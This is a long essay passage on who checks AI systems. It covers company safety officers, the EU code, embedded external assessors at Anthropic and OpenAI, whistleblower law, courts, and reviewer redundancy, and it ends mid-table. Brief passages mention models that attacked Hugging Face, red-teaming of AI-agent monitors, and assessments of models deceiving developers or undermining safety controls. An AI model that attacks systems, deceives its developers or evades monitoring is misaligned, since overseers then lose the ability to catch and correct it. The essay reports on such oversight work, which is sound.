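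Under the current version, staff can choose among several recipients, including at least one executive who does not report to the officer. If a report concerns the officer's conduct, at least one recipient must be a board member. Anthropic promises to investigate promptly, record each report and its findings, and protect people who make reports from retaliation. The board receives a quarterly update that covers both confirmed and unfounded reports. This matters because someone who wanted to bury a complaint would probably call it unfounded.

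The officer still has several roles that can conflict. Suppose an employee thinks the company interpreted one of its own thresholds too leniently so that it could release a model. The officer may have made that interpretation, approved the release that relied on it, and overseen the budget for the tests. The policy does not name an investigator, so if the employee reports the matter to the officer, the officer would presumably investigate it too, unless someone assigned the job elsewhere.

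The employee can avoid this by choosing the other executive, but that person may well report to the chief executive, who approved the same release. The policy guarantees that a director will receive a report only if it is about the officer, so a report about the chief executive alone might not reach a director.

Anthropic also shares its complete Risk Reports with at least 200 employees, so that many people can notice if the published version omits something important. It promises not to use agreements that would stop former staff from raising safety concerns. About once a year, it commissions an outside review of whether it followed its main procedures. The policy limits the reviewers to procedure, so they can establish that the officer signed a report on time, but they do not judge whether the officer was right to sign it.

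Anthropic has found at least some small breaches through its written process. When it revised the policy in October 2024, it disclosed a few cases in which it had not fully met the old version's requirements, such as evaluations finished three days late. The newer reporting routes are harder to assess because Anthropic does not have to publish how many reports employees make. It may tell the public about a serious breach it has confirmed, but it does not have to. Outsiders can read the rules but cannot tell whether anyone has used the route around the officer.

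### The EU code of practice

Independent experts drafted the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, and the European Commission published it in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but it gives a company a recognised way to show that it complies with the AI Act. The chapter on safety and security applies to the developers of the most powerful models. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed the code.

The chapter lists four responsibilities for a company to assign. A board committee or another independent body should supervise how the company manages its most serious risks (*oversight*). The executives whose work creates these risks, such as the head of research or product, should manage them (*ownership*). At least one senior executive, such as a chief risk officer, should help those executives and monitor them (*support and monitoring*). Someone such as the head of internal audit should check whether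 the whole process works and report to the board, with outside help where appropriate (*assurance*).

The scheme is close to the three lines model, with the board added on top. Its most useful feature is probably its definition of ownership, which makes it harder for managers to leave their own duties to an officer. Under the code, the head of research cannot hand the risk to a safety lead, because the research creates that risk.

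To prevent one kind of capture, the code also bars the executive in charge of support and monitoring from being responsible for the activities that create the risk, such as research and product development. Under OpenAI's structure since July 2026, neither the chief research officer nor the vice president of research and safety would be a natural choice for this role, though OpenAI may have given it to someone else, such as its chief compliance officer. OpenAI names the Irish directors as overseers but does not identify who holds the other three responsibilities. The company could also argue for a different structure, because following the detailed assignments is only one accepted way to meet the code's requirement.

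The same commitment also addresses overload and sidelining. Companies have to give the people responsible enough staff, money, computing power and information, and encourage staff to raise concerns without fear of retaliation. The code does not specify who makes the final decision on a release or who can halt one. A company has to keep the risks at an acceptable level and explain in its own framework how it decides.

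The code is still mostly a set of written rules. The Commission has only been able to fine developers under this part of the AI Act since August 2026, so it has had little time to build an enforcement record. The table compares the code with the other arrangements.

| | Three lines model | OpenAI | Anthropic | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Proposes** | The department that will run the system | Staff, with reports on the model and its safeguards | Internal experts, in a Risk Report | Executives who own the risk |
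| **Reviews** | Risk and compliance specialists | Safety Advisory Group | Other staff, and usually some outsiders | An executive outside research and product |
| **Decides** | Usually the department's managers | Chief executive or a delegate | Chief executive and officer together | Left to the company |
| **Can stop** | Varies | Leadership, the board, and three teams during training | Chief executive and, apparently, the officer | Left to the company |
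| **Checks afterwards** | Internal audit | A committee of the board | The board, and a yearly outside review of procedure | Internal audit or an equivalent |
| **Evidence of use** | Long record in banks, little in AI companies | Findings on models and two pauses in 2026 | Some disclosed breaches, nothing on the new reporting routes | Very little so far |

### What the AI Act asks of deployers

These structures all belong to large companies. A city that buys a screening tool has no Safety Advisory Group, and the EU AI Act does not require it to create one. The Act divides responsibility between the company that supplies a high-risk system and the organisation that deploys it, and leaves the deployer largely free to organise its own staff.

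Once these duties apply, the supplier must design the system so that the person overseeing it can disregard its results and interrupt it with a stop button or similar control. In the invented city, a caseworker assigned to this oversight might then be able to release a family's rent money even though the screening tool had flagged the claim. This stop authority is limited, because a caseworker who can overrule the tool on one claim may still be unable to switch it off for everyone.

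The city itself must suspend the whole system and inform the supplier and the authorities if it has reason to think that using the tool as instructed endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights. This duty could help an officer who has no veto. Once she has warned in writing that the tool wrongly flags disabled claimants far more often than others, the city would find it hard to argue that it had no reason for concern. The managers could still disagree with her, but ignoring the warning would carry a legal risk.

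The Act requires a second person only when a system identifies people at a distance, for example by matching faces on a camera feed to a list. At least two competent people must then separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. Police, migration and border authorities can be exempt where the law treats the requirement as disproportionate.

For other high-risk systems, the Act does not require a deployer to have internal auditors or to have different people buy and review a system. Suppliers must write down which managers and staff are responsible for what, but deployers have no matching duty. The city could therefore train its caseworkers, keep its logs, report its incidents, and still leave one officer to review all 40 tools.

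## Can outsiders supply a check that insiders cannot?

Outsiders can sometimes catch problems that a single accountable officer misses or that the officer's managers ignore. Their main advantage is that the organisation they are checking does not employ them. In the invented city, the head of benefits might influence the data protection officer's next appraisal but has no say over the career of an inspector from the national regulator. Outsiders who visit many organisations also learn what is normal, so they can recognise unusually weak controls.

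Outsiders are at a disadvantage because they start out knowing very little. They need access to systems and records, the right to report what they find, and usually an employee who can explain where to look. The organisation under review often controls all of these, so it can make the check worthless without openly refusing it.

Outsiders with good access find things that staff have missed. In early 2026, an employee of METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, spent three weeks attacking the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. One person from METR and one from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, later did the same at OpenAI. METR reported that both exercises uncovered new weaknesses.

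### Why assessors moved into the companies

Until recently, outside testers usually saw a model shortly before its public release. In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, argued that this is too late. A model can do damage while only staff are using it, and many risks depend on company procedures that testers cannot learn about by questioning the model. Apollo's main example was the attack on Hugging Face, which happened long before there was a final version to test. Apollo wanted to do embedded evaluation itself, but the example supports its case.

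In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. Sam Altman made much the same promise for OpenAI on 12 September. The two companies kept these promises to different degrees.

### METR at Anthropic

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had begun work with "employee-like access". Anthropic gave the six-person team company equipment and desks. The team's access to internal tools is almost the same as that of Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to a Japanese report by 春夏冬 (2026), *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*.

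METR publishes its own conclusions and Anthropic cannot veto them, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic can, however, require METR to remove some sensitive material, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Two other evaluators, SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, have less access and narrower rights to publish.

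The first test of these terms came three weeks later, in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying this evidence could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose the removal, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

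Anthropic's reason is serious, since a detailed account of how a company accelerates its research would help its rivals do the same. But readers now have to trust METR's judgement instead of checking it. METR acknowledged that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, which is when a second expert would be most useful. The researcher Ajeya Cotra argues more generally in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might escape human control, so other researchers need to see the evidence before anyone can develop standards for judging it.

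### OpenAI's four assessors

On 16 November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations. Each has its own subject:

| Assessor | What it examines | Particular terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine their safety controls, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| Goodfire | What happens inside a model during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, but will publish some findings |
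| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, and probably its monitoring systems later | Sets its own priorities within that run |
| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own tests detect deception and manipulation | Six weeks from early December; takes no payment |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the terms most clearly. Transluce's staff can use a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI keeps for internal use, and read the models' unedited reasoning. OpenAI decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused, and how the refusals affected its conclusions. OpenAI also approves each staff member and can screen them for security problems and conflicts of interest.

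Transluce controls the text of its report, but OpenAI sees it in advance and can request the removal of non-public information. Transluce also cannot publish results about models that OpenAI has not released. This is a large gap, because some of the models that attacked Hugging Face were unreleased. However, the complete findings go to the Safety and Security Committee, the board committee that can review OpenAI's release decisions.

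OpenAI can also ask assessors to delay publication. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that in September the company had already listed time to fix problems among its principles for outside assessment. A short delay is sensible when a report describes a security hole attackers could use. But if OpenAI releases the model before the report appears, the public learns of the problem too late to object.

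If Transluce disagrees with OpenAI about access or redactions, it can go to its contact at the company, then to executives and the Safety and Security Committee, or directly to the committee if that fails. The committee is part of the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of the company's governance, nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board. The committee is therefore more independent than an executive, but it is not an outside arbitrator.

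OpenAI's rules also include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, which usually limit how soon people can move between an assessor and the company. People do make that move, including Mikita Balesni, who was a founding member of Apollo Research before he joined OpenAI.

### Less access than an employee

The November agreements fell short of Altman's promise. Transluce wrote that its access was not comparable to an employee's. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors, because nobody had forced OpenAI to accept any, but saw the terms as a retreat from Altman's promise.

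One of the main restrictions is on contact with staff. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that Apollo can speak freely only with employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that no assessor could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages.

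Suppose 300 people work on a model, three of them know about a serious flaw, and the assessors can speak freely to 20. If OpenAI chose the 20 at random, the chance that they included at least one of the three would be

1 − (280/300 × 279/299 × 278/298) = 19%.

OpenAI would not choose at random. The chance would be higher if it picked the people closest to the testing and lower if it left out known critics. Either way, a nervous employee who is not on the list is unlikely to come forward if the assessors have to tell OpenAI first.

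According to Apollo's announcement, which Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it, even in approved conversations, unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. This rule protects OpenAI from rumours. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

OpenAI replied to NPR that no standards yet exist for assessments of this kind, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, described the access as deep and focused on the tools that matter most for judging safety claims.

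No law obliges either company to host these assessors. The EU code of practice commits its signatories to bring in independent evaluators for their riskiest models, with exceptions, but it does not require a company to let them work in its offices. OpenAI's pilots with Apollo and Transluce also end automatically. Transluce plans a fuller assessment in early 2027, but it and OpenAI have not settled the details.

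### When the inside contact loses his job

Even an independent assessor can depend on one employee of the company under review. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI asked METR to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August 2026. Its technical point of contact at OpenAI was Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher. About a month after the report, OpenAI dismissed him and two other safety researchers, Balesni and Jasmine Wang. By 2 October, Tech Times' *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026) had reported that some of the allegedly shared information might have gone to an outside safety organisation.

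OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information", as Chan (2026) reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. The company denied that the dismissals were related to safety concerns or speaking out, but gave no details.

The three responded on social media and in an open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. Korbak wrote that OpenAI had told him the problem was how he communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. According to the letter, OpenAI was still writing its policies during the investigation, and Korbak tried to follow them as they stood. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep models' reasoning readable so that people can monitor it. He said he had checked with his managers and removed sensitive details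 before sharing anything.

Wang's case was different. An executive had given her access to a mailbox for recruiting. When she no longer needed it, she asked the IT department to remove her access, but it didn't. She then opened a sensitive email by accident and told the executive within minutes. All three denied leaking to the press.

Both accounts could be partly true. An employee can break a confidentiality rule in good faith, especially if the rule is new, and a company can legitimately keep secrets even from an assessor it invited. Outsiders cannot settle the question without knowing what Korbak shared and what OpenAI's policy was at the time.

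The researchers sent the letter to the Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and a third oversight body. They asked OpenAI to keep its promise to embed outside auditors, to stop developments that would make models harder to monitor, and to support open discussion between its safety staff and outside experts. They also asked for clear rules on how employees may work with outside organisations, because they worried that colleagues who could not tell what was allowed would stop talking.

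OpenAI continued to work with METR, which published its test of OpenAI's monitoring on 22 October and became one of the four assessors in November. Lists of approved employees partly meet the letter's request for clear rules, but they restrict the contact that the rules were supposed to protect.

The risk to an outside check is easy to reduce. A company can give each assessor two contacts who report to different executives, set out in writing before an investigation starts what those contacts may share, and send any dispute over sharing to a director before anyone loses a job. Otherwise, the next contact may decide it is safest to share very little, and the assessor might never know what it missed.

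### Can companies capture their assessors?

A company can influence its assessors without paying them. Gyges (2026) made the case against METR bluntly in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, an essay published a month before METR's team started work. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it worked from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. It had about 35 staff, while Anthropic employs thousands. It refuses cash from AI companies but accepts free use of their models, which can be worth a great deal.

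Gyges also traced some of METR's funding to Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic organisation whose main donors have invested in Anthropic and whose former chief executive now works there. Gyges considered METR's personal ties to Anthropic the most serious problem. Gyges's lowest-ranked objection, that METR has no power Anthropic cannot take away, also matters. Anthropic has compared its embedded assessors to bank examiners, but bank examiners work for the government, and a bank cannot make them leave.

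The outside assessor METR is funded by donations and has a policy of disclosing any conflict of interest it cannot remove. In August 2026 it reported about $71 million in new funding commitments over six months, so it is unlikely to need money from any single company. But it needs companies to give it access, and an assessor that depends on a company's permission may soften a finding without noticing. Gyges suggested that METR hire an accounting firm to review its conflicts publicly, which would be a modest cost given its funding.

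Accenture would have a harder time showing independence because it has a commercial interest in the success of Anthropic's models. In December 2025 it announced a joint business group with Anthropic to sell services that use them. Mowshowitz thought Goodfire's role looked much like contract work for OpenAI. OpenAI had also considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, according to a report by The Information that Mowshowitz cites, but Goodfire turned the idea down.

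The main reply to the objection is that assessors publish. If METR went easy on Anthropic, other researchers could read its reasoning and criticise it, whereas nobody outside the city sees the DPO's advice to the head of benefits. But outsiders can check only the evidence that gets published. METR's November report is encouraging in one way, because it disclosed that Anthropic had removed most of the best evidence, a fact that a captured assessor would have been tempted to play down.

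Having several assessors also helps, but OpenAI's four mostly examine different questions, so they widen coverage more than they provide second opinions. If each would miss a serious problem one time in three and only one examines it, the chance of missing it is still one in three. OpenAI also decides how much each assessor can see, so limits on access could make all four fail together.

### Legal protection for people who report problems

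Employees can also take what they know to someone outside, and the company cannot remove that option. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, bars developers of the most powerful models from punishing certain employees who report a danger. The employee must reasonably believe that the company has broken the act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger resulting from a *catastrophic risk*. This is roughly a risk that a single incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

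The protection covers reports to the state's attorney general, to federal authorities, and to people inside the company who have power over the employee or can investigate the problem. An employee who sues must show that the report contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same without the report. This protection is much stronger than the one the GDPR gives data protection officers, which makes it easier for an employer to defend its actions as part of a reorganisation.

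The law is also limited to employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer elsewhere in the company may not be covered. METR is not one of the listed recipients, so Korbak's conversations with it would not count as protected reports. Starting in 2027, the attorney general has to publish an annual summary of reports, which will be the first public evidence of whether people use the law.

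Companies have also added their own rules. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* prohibits retaliation and confirms that employees can go to government agencies, and the company has run an anonymous hotline since 2024. AIWI, an organisation that supports whistleblowers at AI companies, called the policy the most comprehensive published by any leading AI company in an undated comparison. At that time, xAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had published none. Anthropic's internal reporting routes let staff bypass its accountable officer, but like any company policy, they offer less security than a law.

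The European Union's 2019 whistleblower directive protects more people, including employees, contractors and job applicants. It covers reports of breaches of many EU laws, including data protection law and, since August 2026, the AI Act. People can report inside the organisation or go straight to an authority. They can go public if the authority does not act in time, or sooner if there is an imminent danger to the public. If the employer then punishes them, it has to prove that it had another reason.

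A caseworker in the invented city who sees the screening tool wrongly withholding rent money would probably have this protection if she reported a breach of data protection law. California's AI act would not cover her, even if the city's supplier were a large AI company, because she does not work for the developer and the harm is too small to count as catastrophic.

### Regulators and courts

The GDPR gives regulators a contact inside the organisation. A data protection officer (DPO) has to cooperate with the data protection authority and can consult it about any matter. The authority can therefore question the DPO directly, and the Article 29 Working Party's guidelines confirm that a DPO's duty of secrecy does not rule out asking the authority for advice. OpenAI created Korbak's role as METR's contact and could end it, whereas the law establishes the role of the city's officer and forbids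 the city to dismiss her for talking to the regulator.

Unlike an invited assessor, a data protection authority can demand documents, inspect premises and ban the use of personal data, which would stop the benefits screener. If the city's impact assessment finds a high risk that the city cannot reduce, the city must consult the authority before it starts using the screener. The authority then has eight weeks to give written advice, or up to 14 in complex cases. But the city writes the assessment, so a department that describes its tool as harmless will not trigger the consultation.

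Regulators also depend on insiders to tell them where to look, as when anonymous tips started the Telenor investigation. If the city's officer is the only employee who understands the screening tool, the regulator depends on her too, and she might be reluctant to report problems with it if she helped to choose it.

Courts can force an organisation to explain itself even when no insider objects. In 2020, after civil society groups sued, a court in The Hague stopped SyRI, a system the Dutch government used to flag people who might be committing benefit fraud. The government had not disclosed how the risk model worked, and the court found the law behind SyRI too opaque to justify the intrusion into people's private lives. The judges did not need to show that the model had wrongly accused anyone.

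The same year, the English Court of Appeal ruled against South Wales Police over live facial recognition. The police had never checked whether the software was biased by race or sex. The manufacturer had kept its training data secret for commercial reasons, which the judges found understandable, but they did not think this excused the police from making their own checks. Any council that accepts a supplier's assurance without testing it faces the same problem.

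Court cases are slow and need somebody who knows enough to sue. In Australia, the Federal Court declared a Robodebt debt unlawful only after the scheme had been running for years. People flagged by a screening tool may not know that software was involved, so the first challenge often comes from a charity or a journalist. Courts are therefore better at ending a bad system and making other organisations more cautious than at catching the system before it does harm.

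### What hospitals and councils can obtain

A hospital or council cannot embed METR's assessors in its offices, and would gain little if it could, because those assessors study whether powerful models might deceive their developers or escape control. Their reports might help a buyer choose between suppliers, but would not show whether a benefits screener wrongly flags disabled claimants or whether an AI scribe records the right drug.

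The best time to arrange an outside check is before signing the contract. A buyer can ask for the supplier's test results broken down by the groups the buyer serves, the right to run its own tests, prompt notice of incidents and updates, and access for an independent auditor. The European Commission has published model contract clauses, including audit provisions, for public bodies that buy AI. A large hospital has some power to insist on these terms, but a town of 10,000 people buying the same product may have to accept the standard contract.

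Small organisations can share the testing. In Ontario, evaluators tried each AI scribe on two simulated consultations, which was enough to expose scribes that failed often. But if a scribe records the wrong drug in one consultation in 20, two tests have only about a 10% chance of revealing the fault (1 − 0.95²). If 20 hospitals each contributed three recorded consultations, with patients' consent or with actors, the 60 tests would have about a 95% chance of revealing it. Each hospital would do an afternoon's work, and all of them could use the result when negotiating with the supplier.

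The council can also ask an internal auditor from a neighbouring council to review a few of its tools each year, and lend its own auditor in return. The visiting auditor has no stake in the purchase and works under a different chief executive. Auditors who review each other's councils might be reluctant to be harsh, so the exchange works better among four or five councils in a ring, where no council audits the one that audits it.

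## When does sharing the responsibility help, and when does it leave nobody responsible?

A deputy, an auditor, a committee or an outside assessor can catch faults in an AI system that a lone accountable officer misses. But each of them also gives the others a reason to assume that somebody else has checked. If everyone assumes this, the group does worse than one careful person would.

### The case for naming one person

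The political theorist Dennis Thompson named the problem of many hands in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). Many officials contribute to a government decision in different ways, which makes it difficult to hold any of them morally responsible. Thompson preferred to ask whether each person's acts or omissions helped to cause the outcome, and whether the person acted knowingly and freely. He rejected the two usual answers, which blame either whoever is at the top, even if that person neither knew about the decision nor could have prevented it, or the whole group, including the official who objected.

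By Thompson's test, the invented city's data protection officer would be responsible for signing a form she had not read properly, but not for a decision to withhold rent money that nobody told her about.

*An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility* (Braham and van Hees, 2009) argues that Thompson and others concluded too quickly that responsibility goes missing when people act together. It is often divided among them instead. The vendor is responsible for poor testing, the head of benefits for withholding the money and the officer for a hasty review, but nobody is responsible for the whole. A family that has lost its rent money may not notice the difference, because each person it complains to can truthfully point to somebody else's part.

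Working out who was responsible after a failure is slow. The Robodebt royal commission took almost eleven months to establish who had known what. An organisation that names someone for each decision beforehand avoids much of that work, and the person named knows in advance that they will have to answer for the decision. *Designing Responsibility* (Thompson, 2017) moves in this direction by putting more weight on making people responsible for designing organisations well than on finding culprits after a failure.

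### What people do when others share the job

In *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (1968), psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané tested whether people do less when others could act instead. They had students talk over an intercom from separate rooms, where one of the voices was a recording of someone who seemed to have a seizure. Before the seizure ended, 85% of participants who believed nobody else could hear went for help, compared with 62% of those who believed one other person was listening and 31% of those who believed four others were. Darley and Latané called this *diffusion of responsibility*.

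Although each bystander is less likely to act in a group, the victim may be just as likely to get help. If five people each have a 31% chance of acting, and act independently, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.69⁵, or about 84%. That is about the same as with one listener, though help would come more slowly. The odds can be better in real emergencies. In *Would I Be Helped?*, Richard Philpot and colleagues (2020) studied security-camera footage of 219 street conflicts in three countries. At least one bystander intervened in nine out of ten conflicts, and help was more likely when more people were present.

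Finding a fault takes effort, unlike noticing a fight in the street, so reviewing is closer to the experiments on *social loafing*, the tendency to work less hard in a group. In *Many Hands Make Light the Work* (1979), Bibb Latané, Kipling Williams and Stephen Harkins asked students to shout as loudly as they could. Those who believed that one other person was shouting with them produced about 82% of the noise they made alone. In 1981, the same researchers found that the loafing disappeared when people thought the experimenters could measure each person's noise separately. This is a good reason to have each reviewer write down what they personally checked.

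Useful evidence comes from hospitals, where nurses check each other's work on dangerous drugs. Johanna Westbrook and colleagues (2021), in *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, observed nurses in an Australian children's hospital giving more than 5,000 doses, about 3,500 of which required a double check. The second nurse checked independently in only 1% of those cases. In more than 90%, the first nurse shared information that could influence the second. Required double checks were not associated with fewer errors. The study was observational, so it can't rule out that nurses took more care over the harder doses, but it shows how easily the second nurse can end up agreeing with the first instead of checking independently.

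### One named person for each duty in British banking

Britain has tried to fix diffused responsibility by law. The Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards complained that senior bankers had escaped blame by claiming ignorance or hiding behind collective decisions. It concluded that "a buck that does not stop with an individual stops nowhere". This led to the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which began in banks in March 2016 and now covers most financial firms. Two regulators run it. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, oversees the soundness of banks and insurers, and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) oversees how firms treat customers and markets.

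The PRA's *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020) describes how the regime works. Each senior manager, such as the chief executive, the head of operations or the chair of the risk committee, has a written statement of the duties they answer for. The firm combines these statements in a map of who manages what. To prevent gaps, regulators also list duties that some senior manager must hold, including the firm's approach to outsourcing and to whistleblowing. Managers must take reasonable steps to control their part of the business, including when they delegate work, but they do not have to guarantee a good outcome.

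The regime assigns each duty to one person, and executive duties usually go to someone who already runs the activity. The head of operations answers for the firm's technology and can spend money on fixing it. The board also keeps its collective responsibility. This is very different from making one officer accountable for AI. In the city, the equivalent would be to make the head of benefits responsible for the screening tool and leave the data protection officer to advise.

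Evidence on whether the regime works is favourable but weak. The PRA found that 94% of the senior managers and 96% of the firms that answered its survey thought the regime had improved behaviour. About 70% of the PRA's own supervisors found that it helped them hold individuals to account. The PRA advised caution because it was surveying firms it regulates. Reid notes in *Evaluating the outcomes of SMCR* that the roughly 120 firms surveyed were fewer than a tenth of the 1,500 the PRA supervised. The FCA interviewed only 45 people at 15 firms for a 2019 review, according to a software vendor's summary, Behavox's *FCA Releases SM&CR Banking Stocktake Report* (2019).

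A separate survey of bank staff by the Banking Standards Board, an industry body, is harder to dismiss. The share who agreed that senior leaders take responsibility, especially when things go wrong, rose from 58% in 2016 to 66% in 2019. Banks were under pressure from several directions in those years, and the survey had no comparison group, so the regime may account for only part of the rise.

Punishment has been rare. Between 2016 and October 2020, firms notified the PRA of 16 disciplinary cases against senior managers for breaking the conduct rules, in a system with about 7,850 senior posts. The PRA called this number modest. From 2014 to 2018, firms reported nearly 400 serious events that led them to cut somebody's variable pay, but the data did not show that the regime had increased such cuts. Few punishments could mean that managers behave well or that firms don't report them.

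The case most like an AI failure is TSB's move of its customers' accounts to a new platform in April 2018, which left many customers unable to use them. In 2023 the PRA fined the bank's chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620. It found that he had not made sure the bank obtained enough assurance that its supplier was ready to run the platform. A head of benefits who accepts a vendor's test results without question makes a similar mistake. The regime gave the PRA a person to pursue, but it did not prevent the failure, and the fine took five years.

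### Reforming the regime

These rules were designed to prevent the problem of many hands, and the British government wants to halve their administrative burden while keeping individual accountability. Most of the 58 responses to its consultation supported simplification, but HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026) reports that some respondents warned that cutting the number of senior posts too far could leave gaps or put too much responsibility on the people who remained. The government decided not to legislate on the number of posts because regulators could already change it.

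The regulators published detailed proposals on 22 October 2026. EconoTimes' *UK Regulators Propose Ending Certification for About 139,000 People* (2026) reported that the proposals would end formal certification for staff below senior-manager level whose work could cause serious harm. Firms would still have to check that these people were suitable. For some senior posts, a firm could appoint someone and notify the regulators instead of waiting for approval. The FCA acknowledged that it might have less information and fewer ways to prevent problems. Law360's *FCA Senior Manager Reforms Could Open Door To Bad Apples* reported lawyers' warnings that unsuitable managers could be appointed.

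The changes depend on the UK Parliament's *Financial Services and Markets Bill [HL]* (2026), which reached the House of Commons in September and was still going through Parliament in late November. The FCA expects to settle the rules in the first half of 2027. Senior managers would keep their legal duty to take reasonable steps, so the reform would mostly remove checks on appointments while keeping named people responsible.

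The regulators also have to decide how the regime applies when AI makes decisions. The FCA commissioned the Mills Review on this subject and published it in July 2026. *FCA's Mills Review Charts a Course for AI-Enabled Retail Financial Services* (Kirk, Toms and colleagues, 2026), a law firm's summary, reports that the review judged the regime sound where AI assists staff, but thought it needed clarifying where decisions are spread across several systems. The review also concluded that supervisors can no longer look at each firm separately, because many firms may depend on the same AI. If fifty banks all bought the same faulty model, they could fail together even if each had a well-chosen responsible manager.

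Several managers in one firm may have to answer for the same AI tool. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard thinks it unlikely that a manager could escape responsibility for AI in their own department by pointing to the head of IT or the head of risk. This helps because none of them can assume that AI is somebody else's job, but it weakens the aim of having one named person responsible for each duty. A firm can reduce this problem by recording which manager decides whether a tool runs and which others have to supply information for that decision.

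### Redundancy and its critics

Engineers would object to making one person responsible by asking what happens when that person makes a mistake. Martin Landau's *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap* (1969) applied their thinking to public administration, where reformers at the time treated any overlap between agencies as waste. Landau argued that an organisation whose parts can stand in for each other may be more reliable than any of its parts, and that the risk of total failure falls much faster than the cost of the extra parts rises. He thought the American constitution owed some of its durability to branches of government with overlapping powers. His argument holds only if the parts do not fail for the same reason.

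Scott Sagan, a political scientist who has studied accidents and near-accidents with nuclear weapons, doubted that organisations meet that condition. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), he explained why adding guards may not make a nuclear site safer. An additional guard could be a thief, and a single insider may be able to defeat the other guards. Guards may also slack because they count on their colleagues. Managers who feel well protected may take more risks, which Sagan called overcompensation.

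All of these have close counterparts in AI review. If any one of several reviewers can approve a tool, a department can look for the most lenient, so adding reviewers makes approval easier. Westbrook's study of nurses shows how a second check can lose its value. A department that knows two people will review its next tool may test it less thoroughly itself.

The 1986 loss of the space shuttle Challenger is a well-known example of misplaced faith in a backup. A joint in its booster rocket had two rubber seals. NASA formally stopped counting the second as a reliable backup in 1982, but some managers and engineers kept treating it as one. The launch morning was unusually cold, and the cold helped cause both seals to fail. If the joint had had only one seal, earlier damage to it might have alarmed people more.

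Landau and Sagan disagree less than it seems. Landau described what overlap achieves if the overlapping parts are independent and everyone keeps working hard, and Sagan explained why organisations struggle to meet those conditions.

### The arithmetic of several reviewers

Two reviewers who each miss 20% of harmful AI tools would together miss only 4%, provided that their mistakes are unrelated.

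Now suppose that half of each reviewer's misses have a shared cause, such as a misleading document from the vendor. Reliability engineers handle this with the *beta-factor model*, in which β is the share of failures that hit every component at once. If q is the chance that one reviewer misses a harmful tool, the chance that both do is roughly

βq + ((1 − β)q)² = 0.1 + 0.1² = 11%.

More reviewers barely help after that. Ten reviewers with the same shared cause would still miss about 10%, because all ten read the misleading document. If two reviewers could cut the shared part of their misses from half to a quarter, say by running one test of their own, they would miss 0.05 + 0.15², or about 7%. Giving one reviewer a separate source of information can therefore reduce misses more than adding eight reviewers without one.

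Sharing the job may also make reviewers less careful. If one reviewer working alone catches 80% of problems, two independent reviewers miss more only if each catches fewer than about 55%, since 0.45² is about 20%. That would be a large drop in care. If their effort fell to 82% of the solo level, as the noise did when students shouted in pairs, each would catch about 66% and together they would miss about 12%. Reading test results is very different from shouting, so this is only an indication of scale. But if half of each reviewer's misses also had a shared cause, together they would miss 0.172 + 0.172² = 20%, the same as one reviewer working alone.

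A second reviewer also increases false alarms. If each reviewer independently objects to 10% of sound tools, and either can stop a tool, together they stop 1 − 0.9² = 19% of sound tools. Requiring both to object would reduce this to 1%, but if each catches 80% of harmful tools, they would then stop only 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of them.

| Reviewers | Harmful tools missed | Sound tools stopped |
|---|---|---|
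| One who catches 80% | 20% | 10% |
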